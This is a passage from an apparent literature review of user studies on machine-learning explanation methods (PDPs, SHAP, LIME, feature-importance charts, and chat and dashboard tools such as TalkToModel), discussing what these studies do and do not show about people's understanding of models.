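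Selbæk and Hammer calculated how closely PDPs can match a model when combined perfectly, using the same sum that worked for the additive lender. They prove that when features are independent, no other sum of one-feature curves comes closer to the model, so any remaining error comes from interactions. In the matching lender, for example, recoding 0 as −1 gives the formula 0.5 + 0.4 × income × debt. Averaging over one feature while holding the other fixed makes the product zero, so the interaction does not appear in either PDP.

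They then compared four explanation methods on 13 real datasets and four types of model. One was accumulated local effects (ALE), which is similar to the PDP but avoids most impossible combinations by adding up small changes among cases with similar values. SHAP and LIME explain single cases, so the researchers averaged the scores of many cases within ranges of each feature to get a curve.

| Source of the curves | R² when simply added up | R² after fitting a weight to each curve |
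|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Average output at each feature value, no explanation | not reported | 0.781 |

SHAP's lead over PDPs comes from correlated features. PDPs were slightly ahead on all five synthetic datasets with independent features. SHAP's lead also shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018 once the curves have fitted weights, so the curves differ more in scale than in shape. LIME's low score is also mostly due to scale, because its fitting procedure shrinks the weights.

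The last row matters most for user studies because the researchers produced it without any explanation, by averaging the model's outputs at each value of a feature. PDPs beat this by only 0.024. Someone who had seen enough cases with their outputs could in principle work out nearly as much as someone with the charts, so a PDP has more room to help when participants see few examples.

These figures slightly overstate how well PDPs do, because Selbæk and Hammer left out a dataset on which one model's PDPs did so badly that it dominated the averages. A person working by hand also could not come close to these figures. The spam email dataset has 57 features, so predicting the model's output for a single message would mean reading 57 curves and adding the results. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation can score well on their measure and still be useless to a practitioner.

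### What one explanation leaves open

Many studies explain a few cases and then test participants on others. Günther and colleagues examine when an explanation of one case is informative about other cases. Seeing the model's output for the explained case lets a reader rule out any model that would give a different output. Seeing the explanation lets the reader also rule out any model that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the output alone left possible.

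For decision trees of unlimited depth on continuous features, SHAP fails this test. The SHAP values of a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite list of other cases and give them any outputs without changing those SHAP values. This is true even of additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth. If the depth is limited, SHAP becomes informative, because the tree no longer has enough branches to isolate every case. Passing the test is a low standard, since an explanation can rule out some patterns of outputs without letting a reader predict well. But the failure shows that a reader who generalises from one explanation is assuming that the model is fairly simple, which the SHAP values do not establish.

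*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for what-if questions. The result covers SHAP and other methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output. If the model is as flexible as a neural network, any score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the model near that case. Someone who sees only the score is therefore not guaranteed to predict better than by guessing whether raising the feature will raise the output.

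In the bicycle-rental model, for example, a day at 25 degrees is warmer than average, so temperature will usually have a positive SHAP value. But the predicted rentals dip near 30 degrees, so a still warmer day would get a lower prediction. This dip appears in the PDP but not in the SHAP value.

A proof that covers every possible model may understate how well explanations work on the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight standard tabular and image datasets. SHAP was still close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature. On simple tabular data, LIME and the plain slope of the model's output could do better.

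### Simulated users

Another way to find out what information an explanation contains is to train a machine to use it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022; not the Chen and colleagues who studied human intuitions) did this for three tasks. The simulated user is a neural network trained on examples of what a participant would see, such as a case and its SHAP values, paired with the correct answer to the study's question. It then answers the question for new examples. The researchers train a separate network for each type of explanation and compare the networks' accuracy.

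The researchers compared the results with those of people. The human results for forward simulation come from Hase and Bansal's study. For the other two tasks, the researchers ran their own online experiments with 20 people per condition. In the what-if task, participants judged whether a piece of furniture would cost more if it were longer. In the data-error task, they judged whether missing ages in a model's training data had been filled in with the average.

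| Task | Information shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| What-if | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | Contributions from an additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Contributions from an additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
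| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For the first two tasks, the table gives results for networks trained on 16 examples, about as many as the people had. In the data-error task, each question came with explanations of 1,000 cases, which people saw as scatter plots.

The simulations identified the helpful explanations in all three tasks but predicted people's accuracy poorly. With LIME, the simulated user reached 94.5% accuracy on the what-if questions, while people reached 69.4%. People's scores varied widely because many participants learned to use LIME and others did not. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the simulated user's accuracy as a prediction of human accuracy, or relying on small differences between explanations. The study was also a fairly easy test of a screening method, since it covered only three tasks and the gaps between explanations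 were mostly large.

The forward-simulation result comes partly from looking up LIME's own estimate of the model's output, which the LIME display included. When the network received only LIME's weights, its accuracy after 16 examples was 86.3%, four points higher than that of the network given no explanation.

The what-if result reflects the kind of explanation more than how well people read it. Each price formula added a curve for height to a curve for length, with no interaction. A PDP for length would have shown almost exactly where the price rises and where it falls, but no group saw one. Participants could get the slope from LIME's weights but not from SHAP or the additive model, which gave only the size of each contribution at the current length.

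### Language models as readers

The networks in these simulations have to learn from scratch what an explanation means, whereas a language model can already read one written in English. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to predict how three small language models will answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini is given a question and one model's answer, then predicts the same model's answer to another question about the same passage. It does this with and without an explanation of the first answer, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

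Some explanations were local feature attributions written out as text, naming the sentence or word of the passage that the model had mainly relied on. The model wrote the others itself, either as a justification after its answer or as reasoning before it. The study counts a prediction as correct if it matches the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Gain in correct predictions, in percentage points, across the three models |
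|---|---|
| Most important sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important word, quoted | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attributions rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The prompts printed in the appendix do not include the passage, so an explanation that quotes or paraphrases it gives the reader new facts. A quoted sentence or a chain of reasoning can therefore help the reader predict the model's answer without revealing how the model works. For example, one question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted 1890. After it was given the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini switched to "no answer", which was correct.

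Further tests in the paper support this reading. When GPT-5-mini predicted the answers of Alibaba's Qwen model, seeing Qwen's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 22.3 points, and seeing the reasoning of a different model, Mistral, raised it by 21.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. For Meta's Llama model, quoting the sentence with the highest attribution raised prediction accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence. Choosing the sentence by attribution clearly mattered, but the chosen sentence may have helped because it was relevant to both questions.

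The result for attributions also depends on which model reads them. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the reader, the gain from the quoted sentence on Llama fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from reasoning was still 17.9. The researchers also trained a small model to imitate each of the three, with or without explanations in its training data. Adding attributions changed the small model's accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points.

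### Where machine readers and people differ

A high score from a machine reader shows that the display contains the information needed for the task, even if only as a leaked answer. Testing with a machine reader takes less effort than a human study, so it can help researchers decide which explanations to test on people. A low score is weaker evidence, because the machine reader may have missed information that was in the display. When Chen and colleagues replaced their neural network with a tree-based learner, its accuracy on what-if questions with LIME rose from 48% after 16 examples to 99.6% after 64, although the explanation had not changed.

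Tests with machine readers cannot show whether people will find the information, remember it or believe it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* leaves open how closely a language model's predictions match human understanding. Some researchers try to make the simulation more like human readers by building in human limits. For example, CoAX uses virtual participants that imitate people's reasoning strategies.

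Pilot studies for the furniture experiment found two problems with human participants that testing with a trained network would not reveal. People struggled once an item had three or more features, so the final version used only height and length. The wording of the instructions also misled people. An early version said that a positive importance score means the measurement contributes to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that a longer item would cost more, and answered on that basis instead of learning from the feedback.

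## Reading the charts correctly

Several researchers have tested whether people can read importance charts and feature-effect charts correctly, which can reveal misreadings like the one in the furniture pilots. The chart usually stays on the screen during the test, so most questions only require looking up the answer, and poor memory can't explain the errors. Someone who gets these questions wrong is unlikely to be able to use the chart to predict what the model will do in a new case.

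### Size, direction and addition

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested three charts that display the same SHAP values for one prediction. A bar chart gives each feature a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall plot lays the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction for this case. A force plot puts all the features in one horizontal strip, with those that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other.

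The model estimated Boston house prices from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. The first experiment had 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant used two of the three charts, each for a different house, and answered the same nine questions about both. Two questions were about size (which feature contributed most), four about direction (which features raised or lowered the price) and three about addition (for example, the combined effect of two features).

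The percentages below convert the coefficients of the study's regression into the chance that a typical participant answers correctly.

| Chart | Size | Direction | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force | 77% | 44% | 40% |

People did better on addition questions with the waterfall plot, which is designed to show addition, than with the bar chart, but the difference was not significant overall. They did somewhat better with the waterfall plot on direction and addition questions when it was the second chart they saw. People did worse with the force plot on size and addition questions, mostly when they saw it first.

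Some of this could have come from odd choices in the charts' design. The usual force plot puts the features that raise the price on the left, and the usual waterfall plot runs from bottom to top. Collaris and colleagues reversed both layouts and repeated the study with 279 new participants. Scores hardly changed, although the force plot no longer looked much worse than the others. The researchers tentatively recommend the plain bar chart, which seems sensible because no more elaborate chart clearly beat it.

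The type of question mattered far more than the type of chart. Nearly all participants could find the longest bar, but they got only about half of the other questions right. The wording explains part of the drop. One direction question asked which features would increase the price if the model did not consider them, so participants had to reverse the sign of each bar. One addition question asked for the smallest set of features, out of all 12, that would lift the price above a given amount. Collaris and colleagues rechecked the answers and found that 52% would have been right if the set had not needed to be the smallest.

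The most informative failure was on a question the charts could not answer. It asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct option was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP value describes the contribution of the feature's current value, not what a higher value would do. But 91% of participants said the price would rise or fall. Without this question, the average score on direction questions would be roughly 55% to 60%.

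Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, such as assuming that more crime lowers house prices. The study had no group without a chart, so its results can't show whether people did this or misread the bars. The participants may have been right about the model, since a model trained on real prices probably does lower its estimate as crime rises. Answers were penalised for claiming more than the chart supports, even if they correctly predicted what the model would do.

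### What an importance chart leaves unsaid

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, designed their study around the difference between what an explanation states and what it leaves open. Their 200 participants were crowd workers in the UK, and 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models used seven measurements, such as glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age, to estimate whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, and the other half saw explanations of a small decision tree. Both models were simple enough for the researchers to ensure that every explanation was accurate, so errors in the explanations cannot account for participants' misreadings.

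Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of global feature importance
- a decision surface, which maps how the prediction for one person changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed
- a counterfactual, which is a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, as a formula or a tree diagram

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge whether one statement was true, but not the other. With the importance chart for the decision tree, for example, some participants judged whether the model used only three features and ignored insulin, which the bars showed was true. The other statement was that "increasing one's BMI and Age will increase the predicted risk of having Diabetes". The bars had no sign, so they didn't show whether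 a higher BMI raised or lowered the risk.

| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Global feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39% directly, and the other figures in the last column are calculated from their regression coefficients. Only about 20% of participants answered the open statement about the importance chart correctly, and the rest called it true or false. Choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%.

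People seem to have been reluctant to say they could not infer something. This was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average. Some may have seen it as giving up. General knowledge probably contributed too, because many people have heard that a high BMI goes with diabetes, and a model trained on medical data is likely to have learned this. As with the house prices, a participant who answered "true" may have been right about the model without having learned it from the chart. Xuan and colleagues did ask people to answer from the explanation, but we cannot tell from this item who misread the bars and who ignored them.

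Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Across the four explanations, confidence averaged 72 for the settled statements and 67 for the open ones. For the importance chart alone, confidence did not differ significantly between settled and open statements.

On the settled statement about feature importance, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong (t = 2.2, p = 0.03). On the open statement, people who wrongly called it true or false were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer" (t = −4.02, p < 0.001). Probably little of this second gap comes from people choosing "cannot infer" because they were unsure, which would produce the same pattern without any overconfidence, since participants with low confidence chose that answer only slightly more often than average (1.95 times out of eight).

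Participants who got more of the settled statements right did not do significantly better on the open ones, so being good at reading the explanations did not keep people from reading too much into them. People with higher scores on a short graph-literacy test did slightly worse on the settled statements (a correlation of −0.20). When Collaris and colleagues pooled their two experiments, people who reported knowing more about AI also scored slightly lower. In Xuan and colleagues' study, however, more education went with better scores on both kinds of statement.

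### Reading feature-effect charts

The decision surface in Xuan and colleagues' study is a two-feature version of a ceteris paribus curve. A typical statement was that raising this person's glucose to 135, with everything else unchanged, would move the prediction from low risk to high risk. Participants could check this what-if statement just by finding the right point on the map, and 85% of answers were correct, the highest score in the study.

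The open statement for this chart was that BMI and glucose were the two most influential of the seven features for this person. Only about a quarter of participants recognised that the chart could not show this. The researchers had picked the two features at random from those the model used, but many participants apparently assumed that a chart would show the most influential features.

Few controlled studies test whether people can read a partial-dependence plot. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) tested a similar chart, the contribution curves of additive models. Participants first answered five questions from a standard test of reading line graphs, then read specific values off curves with different visual properties. They also ranked the plots by mental effort and rated that effort on a nine-point scale. The results can help designers draw readable curves, but understanding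 what a curve implies about a model takes more than reading its values correctly.

A PDP test should also include statements that can't be judged true or false from the chart. For the lender in the first section, the PDP for debt falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the cut-off for a loan is 0.5. Suppose a quiz shows this chart with the statement that some applicants would lose their loan if they took on large debts. The statement is false for this lender, but the right answer is that the chart doesn't give enough information to tell, because a PDP shows only an average. A participant could read both points on the curve correctly and still answer "true".

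The best-documented attempt to have people use effect curves is Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, a study of 12 data scientists at a large technology company. Gamut is a program for exploring additive models. It draws one contribution curve per feature, next to a waterfall plot for a single case and a table of the data. The curves are closely related to PDPs. If an additive model is

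f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

then averaging over all features except the first gives

PDP₁(v) = f₁(v) + [ b + average of f₂ + … + average of f_M ]

The part in brackets does not depend on v, so the PDP has the same shape as the contribution curve and differs only in height. The two charts are not interchangeable for other kinds of model. Hohman and colleagues point out that the contribution curves together are effectively the entire model, whereas a PDP describes each feature separately and assumes that features are uncorrelated.

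One example compares two houses that the model values at $190,606 and $188,620. The first has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295 to its predicted price, and the second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. The curves and waterfall plots show that the model reached similar prices for different reasons, which a user who looked only at the predictions would miss.

After a tutorial, each participant explored two models of their choice, for example of house prices and heart disease, with about ten prepared questions for each. All 12 answered all the questions, taking around 15 minutes per model. This is encouraging, since half of them had only a year of experience with machine learning. But when a user moved the mouse along a curve, the program displayed the model's new prediction for that value, so participants could simply look up the answers to the what-if questions. There was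 also no comparison group, and everyone succeeded, so we can't tell from the quiz how much the curves helped.

The participants also tended to justify an explanation before asking whether it was correct. This did little harm in Gamut, because the curves it showed were part of the model itself. The same habit would be riskier with PDPs of a neural network whose features are strongly correlated, because those curves can be badly distorted. Some participants were more critical. One noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a waterfall plot could add up to a substantial share of the prediction, so looking at only the top few features was not enough.

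### Several rankings for one model

Even when read correctly, an importance ranking can hide how much a feature's effect varies from person to person. SHAP values explain individual predictions, but common software ranks features overall by the average size of their SHAP values. Suppose one feature moves the prediction by 1 for a fifth of people and does nothing for the rest, while another moves it by 0.15 for everyone. Their averages are 0.20 and 0.15, so the first feature ranks higher although it has no effect for 80% of people.

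*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) found something similar in a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average contribution, the usual measure, at 0.73, while hours worked averaged 0.43. But capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Capital losses ranked eighth by average contribution but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest contribution, because a few people had extreme values.

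Seven people who already used tools of this kind, such as data scientists and doctoral students, took part in interviews. Each first saw a notebook with the usual ranking of features and explained what the model had learned, how they would describe it to a non-expert and what they would check next. They then saw a second notebook that added three rankings and answered the same questions again. The added rankings ordered features by the range of their contributions, by the same range without the extremes, and by how often a feature was among the top three for a person.

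When participants saw one ranking, most based their account of the model on a few top features. When they saw four, they began to doubt what they had said. One remarked, "Now I'm a little hesitant", and another said the extra charts had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Several looked into why the rankings disagreed. One participant who had listed capital gains as influential went back to it and worked out that outliers had pulled up its average.

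In that case the new doubt was clearly justified. Okeson and colleagues wanted to reduce confidence, partly because Kaur and colleagues had found that even experienced developers trust such tools too much. But they did not score the answers, so the study cannot show whether people's accounts of the model became more accurate or only more cautious. All seven participants also saw the single ranking first, so being asked the same questions again might have made some of them hesitate. The first notebook already included plots of every feature's contributions for each case, but participants noticed this information only when they saw a simpler chart. They worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in everyday work.

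### Rated and tested understanding

Many studies ask people how well they understand a model instead of testing them, but psychologists have good reason to distrust the answers. In experiments published in 2002, Rozenblit and Keil found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices once they had to explain them. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It is weaker for procedures and for facts such as the names of capitals, where people can easily tell whether they know the answer.

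In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read SHAP explanations. Participants played private lenders on a loan website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with each borrower's risk of default, as predicted by a random forest with seven features. The shading of each cell showed how much that feature had contributed to the prediction. The researchers watched 40 people use the table and then ran the study online with 107 more. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it, which is consistent with the illusion.

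Chromik and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. People may form general rules from a few cases and notice that the rules conflict only when they have to state them. They may also confuse knowing the parts with knowing the mechanism, because a table of contributions lists every feature but doesn't show how the features interact. For example, with the lender who approves applicants when income and debt match, a reader who had mostly seen applicants with large debts would feel sure that high incomes help, and would learn otherwise only when asked about someone without debts.

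The drop in ratings shows that people came to see their first ratings as too high. It does not measure how much they understood, because a difficult quiz can also lower the ratings of people who understood the model fairly well.

In Collaris and colleagues' experiments, people who found a chart more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly. But in the pooled data, people who knew more about AI rated the charts as more informative and scored slightly lower. In Xuan and colleagues' study, participants rated the decision surface and the importance chart as the easiest to understand. Scores with these two explanations were the highest on settled statements and the lowest on open ones, although the open-statement scores were significantly lower only than those with counterfactuals. A high rating for ease may therefore mean that people can read what a chart shows, but it is a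 poor guide to whether they know what the chart leaves out.

This matters for *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), which is otherwise unusually relevant because it covers PDPs, permutation importance and SHAP together. The researchers added all three to DashAI, a program for training models without writing code, and tried it with ten novices and ten experts. Participants watched a video on how to interpret the charts, then produced and analysed explanations of a model that predicted which customers would leave a company. Half used the methods one at a time, and the rest used all three together.

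| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Produce and interpret permutation importance | 100% |
| Produce and interpret a PDP | 90% |
| Produce and interpret SHAP values | 80% |
| Produce all three and interpret them together | 90% |

Only ten people attempted each of these tasks. A task counted as a success if the explanation appeared on the screen and the participant interpreted it aloud, whether or not the interpretation was correct. The 90% for PDPs therefore means that nine people could make the chart and say something about it.

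The rest of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Participants rated the system's predictability fairly high, and Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved perceived predictability. But participants did not have to predict any outputs, and the study had no comparison group without explanations. The trust questionnaire also had low internal consistency (a reliability of 0.60, where 0.70 is the usual minimum).

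Participants typically agreed strongly that the explanations showed them how accurate the model was. This suggests a misunderstanding, because none of the three charts shows accuracy. Even permutation importance gives only the drop in performance when a feature's values are shuffled. Participants may have been thinking of a page with the model's results that they had opened earlier in the session.

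## Answering questions with a dashboard or a chat assistant

In the chart-reading tests, researchers chose which explanation participants saw. People who investigate a model at work usually have many charts and must first find the one that answers their question. Some studies recreate this by giving participants an interactive tool to consult before they answer quiz questions about a model.

The tool is usually a dashboard or a chat assistant. A dashboard spreads charts and tables over several pages that the user clicks through. A chat assistant takes a typed question, runs the matching calculation and displays the result. The quizzes ask about feature importance, the model's errors and what-if changes. These are all look-up questions because the tool can compute the answers.

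### TalkToModel

In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built a chat assistant for models of tabular data and compared it with a popular open-source dashboard. A language model translates each question into a short command. For example, a question about the three most important features for people over 35 becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". The program runs the command and inserts the result into a prewritten sentence, so the language model cannot make up a number.

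To rank the features behind one patient's prediction, TalkToModel computes SHAP values and four versions of LIME, then shows the one that does best on a test of explanation correctness. The test adds small random changes to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output moves:

faithfulness = Σ (k = 1 to K) average of | f(x) − f(x with noise in its top k features) |

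Here x is the patient, f is the model and K is half the number of features. If the explanation correctly identifies the features that matter most, the model's output should change a lot.

The model in the study predicted diabetes using a series of decision trees. The participants were 45 health workers (including doctors, pharmacists and medical scribes) and 13 people with at least graduate-level training in machine learning. Of the health workers, 43 knew nothing about machine learning or had only read about it online.

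Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with each tool, after a tutorial on that tool. Slack and colleagues randomised which tool came first and which block of questions went with it.

| Topic | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance for a group | Top three features for people over 30 with a BMI above 35 | Top three features for people under 23 with glucose below 75 |
| Importance for one patient | Rank of age for patient 188 | Rank of insulin for patient 57 |
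| Two features compared for one patient | Glucose and age for patient 49 | Family-history score and glucose for patient 55 |
| Errors | Number of people wrongly predicted to have diabetes | Number of people with diabetes whom the model missed |
| What-if | Patient 293's probability of diabetes if BMI fell by 5 | Patient 57's probability if glucose rose by 100 and BMI by 3 |

Participants could also choose "Could not determine", which counted as not completing the question. Multiplying the completion rate by the accuracy on completed questions gives the share of all questions that people answered correctly.

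| Group and tool | Completed | Correct, of those completed | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Trained group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Trained group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because people gave up more often with the dashboard. In that column, TalkToModel's advantage is 30 percentage points for health workers and 48 for the trained group. People were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 with the dashboard. Training in machine learning did not noticeably help people use the dashboard, although 13 people are too few to be sure.

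Most health workers preferred TalkToModel, and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Only 54% of the trained group said the same, even though they got every question they completed with it right. One of them wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself". During the quiz, the trained group were about equally confident with both tools, so they apparently did not notice how much better they were doing with TalkToModel.

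Participants may have answered some questions correctly from general knowledge. A health worker asked whether glucose or age matters more for a diabetes prediction would probably say glucose without opening either tool. The study had no group that answered without a tool, so it could not measure how often such guesses are correct. General knowledge would not help with a question about how many people the model misclassified.

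The two tools may also have ranked features differently for the same patient. TalkToModel chose between SHAP and LIME, and on the diabetes data the explanations it chose scored better than SHAP alone on a separate test of correctness, so they must sometimes have differed from SHAP's. If the dashboard used SHAP and the answer key followed TalkToModel, some people could have read the dashboard correctly and still been marked wrong. Slack and colleagues say that all the questions were straightforward to answer with both tools, but they do not report whether the rankings agreed.

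### One patient or the whole dataset

Two questions about which features mattered most for individual patients led to the most errors with the dashboard, accounting for 47.4% of the health workers' mistakes and 44.4% of the trained group's. Slack and colleagues blame the number of steps, because the user has to open the importance page, switch to local explanations, select the right patient and then rank the features.

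It is unclear how unusual this error rate is, because Slack and colleagues' phrase "two questions" has two possible readings. The health workers' percentages correspond to 57 wrong answers, 27 of them on these questions. If the phrase means the two single-patient questions in each block, they make up 40% of the quiz, so 47.4% of the mistakes is not much more than their share. On that reading, health workers got them wrong 30% of the time, compared with 22% for the other questions. If the phrase means one question from each block, the error rates are 60% and 17%.

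The dashboard's layout may also have contributed. It opens on a chart of global feature importance, which people may have used to answer questions about one patient. The chart can mislead them because a feature that ranks high overall may matter little for most people, as in Okeson and colleagues' census model. Slack and colleagues do not report which wrong answers people chose, so we can't tell how many of those answers came from the global chart.

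*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, October 2026) compared the same kind of dashboard with a newer chat tool, the Explainability Assistant. Both tools explained a small decision tree that predicted heart disease with 80% accuracy, and both offered SHAP values, what-if changes and counterfactuals (changes that would reverse a prediction). Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part online without supervision, but the researchers excluded five because their questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other dishonest participation.

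The remaining five participants answered six questions with each tool, about different patients. With both tools, all five correctly reported the model's prediction for a patient and what it would become if one feature changed. With the chat assistant, four of the five correctly named resting blood pressure as the feature that contributed most to patient 39's prediction. When asked the same question about patient 55 with the dashboard, all five answered "thal", a feature recording thalassemia status, which ranked first for the dataset as a whole.

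Barbu and colleagues conclude that the dashboard did not make clear which chart applied to one patient. Two participants said they were unsure, and one wrote, "Thalassemia? Or average of population? That's unclear for me". But they may have been confused about something else. A SHAP waterfall plot for a single patient starts from the average prediction, so "average of population" could be the label of its first bar. The other participant wrote "thal = 3.0" and suggested leaving out the average "as the starting point", which sounds even more like someone reading a single patient's chart. The paper does not report which feature ranked first for patient 55, and if it was also thal, all five participants were right.

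The study also includes a rare observation of someone trying to use a PDP to answer a question. Participants had to find a change that would reverse a patient's prediction. One person using the dashboard wrote that they would "give up" on the PDP because it was "too inconvenient". The other four suggested changes, and one made a series of changes that raised the predicted probability of disease to its maximum.

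A PDP is a poor choice for this task because the average can cross a cut-off when no individual curve does, as with the first lender's PDP for debt. The what-if controls on the same dashboard showed the result for the actual patient. One person giving up therefore shows that someone with several explanations available may pick one that doesn't suit the question, but not that people can't read PDPs.

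The chat assistant chooses between global and local feature importance for the user. When someone asks about patient 39, it calls a function that takes a patient number and returns that patient's SHAP values. Because the user does not need to know that global and local importance differ, a correct answer is not evidence that the user knows this.

This also means the software can make the mistake instead. In a separate test of 343 conversation turns, the language model used in the study called the right function with the right details, or correctly called none, 86.9% of the time. It was right on only 2 of the 15 turns where a request conflicted with the earlier conversation. Users can check the assistant's list of the functions it has called, but they have to know what to look for. When asked what kind of model was making the predictions, one participant named Gemini, the language model that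 ran the chat, instead of the decision tree.

### The same explanations with a better chat assistant

If quiz scores reflected how well people understood the model, they should change little when only the assistant's handling of English improves. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *SimXAI*. They kept TalkToModel's diabetes data, model and explanations, and replaced only the part that interprets questions and writes replies. Thirty people without specialist knowledge answered nine questions with each version.

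| | Original TalkToModel | New chat layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of questions answered | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Time in the chat | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Messages per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |

The new version scored better because more of the answers participants gave were right, not because they gave up less often. They chose "unable to answer" 24 times with each version.

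In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asks, "What if it was 105?" The original assistant takes "it" to mean BMI, so it keeps glucose at 50, sets BMI to 105 and reports a prediction of diabetes. The new one changes glucose to 105 and reports a prediction of no diabetes. Even a careful participant who trusted the original assistant's reply would get the question wrong.

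Scores with TalkToModel also varied widely between studies. Slack and colleagues' health workers correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed, but Nguyen and colleagues' participants managed only 59.0%. The studies used different participants and different quizzes. All of Slack and colleagues' questions made sense on their own, so people could type them into the chat almost word for word. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included follow-up questions, which TalkToModel handled badly. Scores on such quizzes therefore depend heavily on whether the tool can interpret the questions.

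Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the new version helps users understand the model's behaviour, but the evidence shows only that it helps them get answers about the model. Some of the questions were about the data rather than the model, such as how many features the dataset has or what a patient's BMI is.

### Finding an answer and predicting it

When a participant uses TalkToModel to find out how likely patient 293 would be to have diabetes with a lower BMI, the program lowers the BMI, runs the model and shows the probability. The participant has to ask the question properly, read the reply and choose the matching option, but doesn't have to predict what the model will do.

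If people can use a chat assistant to look up a model's outputs, their results on a what-if quiz can't show whether they are able to predict the model. For example, a lender might give each applicant a score from a long table of random numbers. Nobody could predict a new applicant's score, however many examples they had studied. But people could ask the assistant for any applicant's score, so they would do as well on the quiz as they would if the lender used a simple formula.

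Nguyen and colleagues took the right answers to the importance questions from the assistant's explanations, so a high score does not show that the explanations are correct. A participant who repeated a misleading SHAP ranking for a patient would get full marks.

Participants may still learn something about the model as they look up answers. Someone who tries several changes to glucose and sees the predicted probability rise each time could reasonably expect the same for another patient. To test this, researchers have to take the tool away and ask about new cases. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) removed the assistance before the test. People who had used a chat assistant did not do significantly better than people who had used fixed written answers. Mindlin and colleagues (2024) had more encouraging results from dialogue in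 a test of what-if prediction.

A low score is more informative about the tool. If health workers can answer only half of a set of basic questions using a dashboard, many are not getting the information they need to form expectations about the model.

### When finding the answer is enough

A defender of these quizzes could reply that people with access to the model have no reason to predict its output. A doctor who wants to know how a lower BMI would change a patient's predicted risk can enter the lower value and run the model, just as an accountant uses a spreadsheet instead of adding up columns mentally. On this view, the quizzes should measure how quickly and accurately people retrieve answers.

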